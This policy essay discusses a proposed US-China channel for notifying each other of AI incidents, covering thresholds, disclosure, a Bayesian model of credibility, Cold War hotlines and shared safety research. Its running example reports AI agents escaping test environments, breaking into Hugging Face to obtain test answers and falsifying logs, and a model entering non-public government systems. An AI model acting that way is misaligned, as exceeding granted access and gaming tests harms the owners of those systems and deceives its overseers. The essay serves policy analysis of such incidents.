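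A legal duty to report would solve only part of the problem, because a company can't report what its staff have overlooked. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Companies also have reasons to delay, since a report could lead to lawsuits or an investigation. A developer may hesitate even longer if it expects its government to pass the details to Beijing or Washington.

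#### The threshold for notice

The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to tell each other about. In September, Bessent proposed a mechanism for incidents that could affect national security, according to *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026). Triolo and Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested other triggers to VOA, and Karson and Koh wrote a fuller definition. The table applies each proposal to an imagined case in which an American company's agents break into a Chinese software platform, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, and look for test answers.

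| Proposed by | Incidents that would call for notice | Would the imagined case count? |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent | Those that could affect national security | Unclear |
| Triolo | An AI agent gets unauthorised access to online systems in either country | Yes |
| Chan | Serious physical or economic harm | Probably not |
| Karson and Koh | Malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response | Probably not |

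Thresholds based on damage would keep the channel free for emergencies, but they would miss many of the accidents that a rival is most likely to misread. For example, an AI agent that gets into a ministry's files by accident and deletes nothing may harm nobody, but the intrusion looks just like espionage.

This has already happened between allies. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics website. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Under a damage threshold, the United States would probably not have needed to tell China about a similar accident at China's health ministry.

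The governments could therefore use Triolo's trigger for government systems and critical infrastructure, and a damage threshold for everything else. This would produce more notices, including some embarrassing ones, but it would also give officials on both sides regular practice. Karson and Koh want regular exchanges outside emergencies for a similar reason.

#### Who sends and who receives

Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department should run the American end, with technical help from the centre that tests AI models, then called CAISI. The Chinese foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI. This would give each side diplomats who can speak for the government and specialists who understand what happened.

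The American half of this plan looks weaker now than when it was proposed, because the testing centre has lost staff and the Treasury, not the State Department, leads the dialogue.

Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. Companies and universities have much of the knowledge about powerful AI, but only governments have the authority to manage a crisis. She would start modestly, with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. Those contacts need to be matched by expertise, so that an engineer reporting a runaway agent can reach another engineer. MacCarthy and Schonander say the 2024 Geneva talks drifted into trade and politics partly because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials.

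Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that news of any incident affecting the systems that control nuclear weapons, or infrastructure of similar importance, should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

#### What to disclose

A useful first notice could be short. It could give the time the intrusion began, the internet addresses and credentials the agents used, the systems they reached, and whether the agents were still running. The recipient could compare these facts with its own records and use them to shut the agents out.

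Other facts are risky to share. A description of an unpatched software flaw would help the recipient protect itself, but would also help its intelligence service attack others. A full account of what the agents did would reveal how capable the model is. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful even when relations are tense, but expects its survival to depend on how well both sides protect sensitive information.

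Karson and Koh would limit the channel to technical facts and exclude attribution, meaning arguments about who was responsible. They would also have clearly hostile acts by a state handled elsewhere. Those limits could stop officials from using the channel to trade accusations. But at the start, the victim wants to know who was responsible. If a notice listed an American company's addresses but omitted whether the company acted on orders, it would confirm the source of the intrusion without making it less alarming. The sender has to be able to say at least that the event was an accident.

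#### After the notice

The recipient should confirm that it received the notice and ask questions, and the sender should keep reporting until the agents have stopped. Karson and Koh's channel would be voluntary, so neither government would have to promise anything about retaliation. The two sides could later review the case together. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, another IAPS proposal, lists such reviews as one of four functions of a standing dialogue, along with common definitions, routine exchanges of information and procedures for giving notice.

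The reviews of the Hugging Face incident show that outsiders can add to a company's account, and that the company can limit what they examine. OpenAI published a 37-page technical account in August, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day. OpenAI had asked for the outside analysis but restricted it to the events of 7–13 July, according to Fortune (2026), which excluded most of the earlier warning signs. METR still disagreed with OpenAI about the agents' motive. It thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, whereas OpenAI had said they were trying to get the solutions. That difference would matter little to Beijing, but it would matter a great deal if the outsiders had found evidence that a human ordered the agents' actions.

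### Why credibility matters more than speed

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can show how much a notice should change the victim's mind. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose Chinese officials discover an intrusion from an American source and think it 80% likely to be deliberate. They believe the United States would report 90% of real accidents but would also pass off 20% of its attacks as accidents. Out of 100 such intrusions, 80 would be attacks and 20 would be accidents. The United States would send accident notices for 18 of the accidents and 16 of the attacks, so 16 of the 34 notices would be false. A notice should therefore lower the officials' estimate of the chance that the intrusion was deliberate from 80% to about 47%.

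As a formula, with the attacks on top and all the notices below:

(0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.16 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 0.47

If the United States disguised 60% of its attacks, 48 of the 66 notices would be false, and the chance of an attack would fall only to about 73%. The table includes two more cases.

| Accidents reported in time | Attacks passed off as accidents | Chance of an attack after a notice | Chance of an attack after silence |
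|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 47% | 97% |
| 90% | 60% | 73% | 94% |
| 100% | 60% | 71% | 100% |
| 50% | 20% | 62% | 86% |

In the third row, every accident is reported in time over a perfect line, but the sender often uses the line to lie. Perfecting the line lowers the chance of an attack only from 73% to 71%. In the last row, the line is slow and half the honest notices arrive too late to matter, but a notice that does arrive is more reassuring than one in the third row because the sender seldom lies.

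A fast notice can still be decisive if officials have only minutes to act, since even an honest one is useless once they have retaliated. In most cases, though, engineers can give officials more time by blocking the agents than diplomats can by agreeing on a faster hotline, because officials can wait for an explanation once the agents are blocked.

The first row also shows why an incident channel can make things worse. Without a channel, the victim learns nothing from silence, and the estimate stays at 80%. Once the United States has promised to report accidents and usually does, its silence raises the estimate to 97%. American officials who have not yet heard from the company would appear to be hiding an attack. A government could reduce this danger by saying early that it is looking into the incident and doesn't yet know the cause.

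Suspicion also depends on the relationship between the countries. If Australian officials at first thought an American intrusion was only 10% likely to be deliberate, a notice like the one in the first row would lower this to about 2%. Between rivals, the same notice still leaves a nearly even chance that the intrusion was deliberate. The notice may be enough to prevent immediate retaliation, but not to end the crisis.

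The share of attacks that a government disguises can also change, because sending a false notice becomes more tempting the more its rival believes its notices. A government that expects to use the channel again has a reason to resist, since one exposed lie would make its later notices nearly worthless. That reason is weakest just before a war, when the government may never use the channel again.

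Details that the victim can check offer better protection. Suppose the sender hands over logs that match the victim's records in 80% of real accidents but only 20% of disguised attacks. Matching logs would then lower the estimate in the second row from 73% to 40%. The falsified logs at Hugging Face complicate this, because a truthful government could hand over records that its company's agents had altered.

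### Earlier hotlines and incident agreements

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 because messages had travelled dangerously slowly during the Cuban missile crisis the year before. According to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, the Soviet embassy in Washington relied on a runner to take its telegrams. The hotline therefore supports the case for fast communication between rivals. It was a text-printing teletype that connected the two leaderships directly, so the recipient at least knew who had sent a message.

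One early hotline message resembled an incident notice. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* during the Arab–Israeli war in June 1967, President Johnson told Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the ship and had no other purpose. The message worked well partly because Soviet forces watching the American fleet in the Mediterranean could see where the aircraft went. The facts of a cyberattack are seldom so easy to check.

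In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea agreement. Their ships and aircraft had been following one another closely and had sometimes collided. The agreement forbade simulated attacks on the other side's ships, required captains to signal certain manoeuvres, and set up a yearly review of incidents by the two navies. Its main purpose was to prevent accidents. Both navies had an equal interest in that, and they could discuss a near-collision as fellow sailors.

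Some of Xiao's proposals would serve a similar purpose for AI. Xiao wants the two governments to identify kinds of critical infrastructure that need protection and to explore voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. Such rules might help with accidents as well as attacks. If both governments told their developers to keep test agents away from hospitals and power grids, an intrusion there would at least break a rule that the responsible government had accepted, and that government would have to explain how it happened. But while naval officers could see a ship that came too close, investigators may need weeks to discover whose agent entered a network.

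Since 1998, the United States and China have had a rough equivalent of the naval reviews under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. Godek and Elmgren recommend the agreement as a model for AI and think such talks can last when they are regular and narrow in scope and both sides see some value in them. The agreement's record is mixed. China cancelled meetings under it, along with other military talks, in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The meetings resumed only in 2024.

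The direct lines between Washington and Beijing have worked less well. Karson and Koh note that calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and again after American and Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. A separate line between the defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call. China never formally suspended that line in 2022, but it cancelled the surrounding talks, which made the line practically useless. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

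Forty-eight hours is too slow for an AI agent moving through a hospital's computers. But a faster line would not have helped in 1999, 2001 or 2023, because the Chinese government chose not to answer. It may refuse a call to protest or to avoid rewarding American conduct. Refusing to talk during an AI accident could be dangerous for China itself. If a Chinese company's agent entered an American power company's computers and Beijing did not answer, officials in Washington might take the silence as a sign of guilt.

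They might also have learned to ignore Chinese silence. Suppose Beijing reported only 30% of its accidents because it often closed the line for political reasons. With the other figures from the first row, silence would raise the estimated chance of an attack only from 80% to 82%, and a notice would lower it only to 73%, so Washington would learn very little from the channel either way.

Karson and Koh would house the AI channel in civilian agencies, because military contacts are often the first to suffer in a political dispute, though they concede that no channel is immune. Lawfare would also accept an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on the existing hotlines. That would be quick to arrange, but communication about AI incidents would then depend on lines that have failed before. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up the AI channel and to accelerate work on military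 crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Having both would be sensible if the civilian line stays open when the military one closes, which would require officials to agree in advance that neither side will use the AI line to protest.

### Sharing safety knowledge

Rivals have sometimes given each other safety knowledge outright. In the early 1960s the United States told the Soviet Union about the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. The United States gained from this because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed Americans. The early devices were also simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

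The example comes from *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025). The 22 researchers, most of them at Western universities and research organisations, ask which AI safety research resembles those devices and identify four ways cooperation could go wrong.

- It could advance dangerous abilities everywhere. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, makes it both better behaved and more useful.
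- It could help the rival more than it helps the country sharing the knowledge.
- It could expose other secrets. To estimate what an AI cyberattack would do to a power grid, researchers need to know the grid's weaknesses.
- It could give a hostile partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

Bucknall and colleagues apply these risks to four areas of research.

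| Area | What rivals could work on | Main concerns | How to reduce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check claims about a model or a data centre | Inspectors might learn about hardware and security; a hidden flaw could let a country fake compliance | Check only agreed facts, and develop the tools in the open |
| Protocols | Common definitions, safety procedures and incident standards | Governments or companies could bend a standard to their own advantage | Write down what both sides already know |
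| Infrastructure | Shared computers and research software | A partner could tamper with them or use them for something else | Share general testing software |
| Evaluations | Tests of what models can do and how safely they behave | A test could reveal secrets or help a rival improve its models | Choose less sensitive subjects, such as false or biased answers |

They judge that cooperation is easier on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, but they don't want governments to avoid the two harder areas.

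The ranking of verification concerns research on the methods. Rivals can do much of this research without inspecting anything, which matters because a government that fears spies would hardly welcome foreign inspectors in its data centres. American and Soviet scientists worked together in this way on methods for measuring nuclear tests. The research could also help with incident notices. Bucknall and colleagues include "verifiable audits", whose results an outsider can confirm as accurate. If engineers could also make the logs of AI tests hard to alter, a government could send better evidence after an accident. Many of these methods are still immature, and formal proofs that a system meets its specification do not yet work for large language models.

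Protocols suit cooperation between rivals partly because they involve little new knowledge. When both sides write down what they already know, they reveal little and learn little, but they gain a common language. Bucknall and colleagues count incident standards as protocols, including a shared definition of an AI incident and rules on which details to report and to whom.

The ranking is the researchers' judgement, not an experimental result, and it covers the risks of cooperation but not the benefits. A government could reasonably cooperate in a riskier area if it expected to prevent more harm there.

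### Exchanging methods for testing models

Bessent's planned exchange of methods for testing models before release falls in one of the two harder areas in Bucknall and colleagues' ranking. The difficulty depends mostly on what the engineers share.

Tests for the dangers MacCarthy and Schonander list, such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, are among the most sensitive. A good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may show which steps experts consider hardest. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a numerical score for a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a target.

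Sharing methods for drawing out a model's full abilities poses a further problem. Testers need these methods, since a model may look harmless only because nobody prompted it in the right way. But the methods often improve the model too. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers later built that instruction into their products. If American testers shared a new method of this kind, Chinese developers might gain several weeks on their rivals. Officials who object to distillation would also object to sharing such methods.

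The two countries can avoid most of these problems by discussing how to run a testing programme instead of handing over the tests. Officials could explain when developers must test a model, which outsiders see the results, and what result would delay a release. They could also compare ways to detect whether test questions have leaked into a model's training data, which inflates its score. Sharing this knowledge would make both countries' tests more reliable without showing either how to build a more dangerous model, and would help with any shared test of trustworthiness.

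Containment is probably the best subject for a first technical meeting. MacCarthy and Schonander's agenda includes methods for keeping models within safe environments, and Bucknall and colleagues think that testing monitoring and control systems carries less risk than testing the models themselves. An American official could use the Hugging Face incident as a concrete example. Once engineers had repaired the flaws, the official could describe how the models got out and which warning signs staff had missed, without revealing how OpenAI built the models. Chinese developers also test agents on cyber tasks, and Americans would benefit if those agents stayed contained.

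Both sides should share information. China's large developers publish few safety results, so American officials know less about Chinese accidents than Chinese officials can learn about OpenAI's from its reports. A frank description of one failed test at a Chinese company would be more useful to American officials than another statement that AI must remain under human control. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that a realistic aim for the November round was simply to discuss how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

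Researchers already share much of this knowledge without their governments' help. Since 2017, China has been the most common foreign partner of American scientists who write about AI safety, according to Bucknall and colleagues, although most American papers have no foreign co-author. Xiao writes that direct meetings have become rarer, and she wants safe places for them, if necessary in third countries. Scientists should not have to fear that attending a meeting will make later travel harder. Governments could remove that fear fairly easily. Scientists could then discuss published work among themselves, leaving the official dialogue for what they usually can't publish, such as unreported accidents, the limits a government sets before release, and the name of the person to call.
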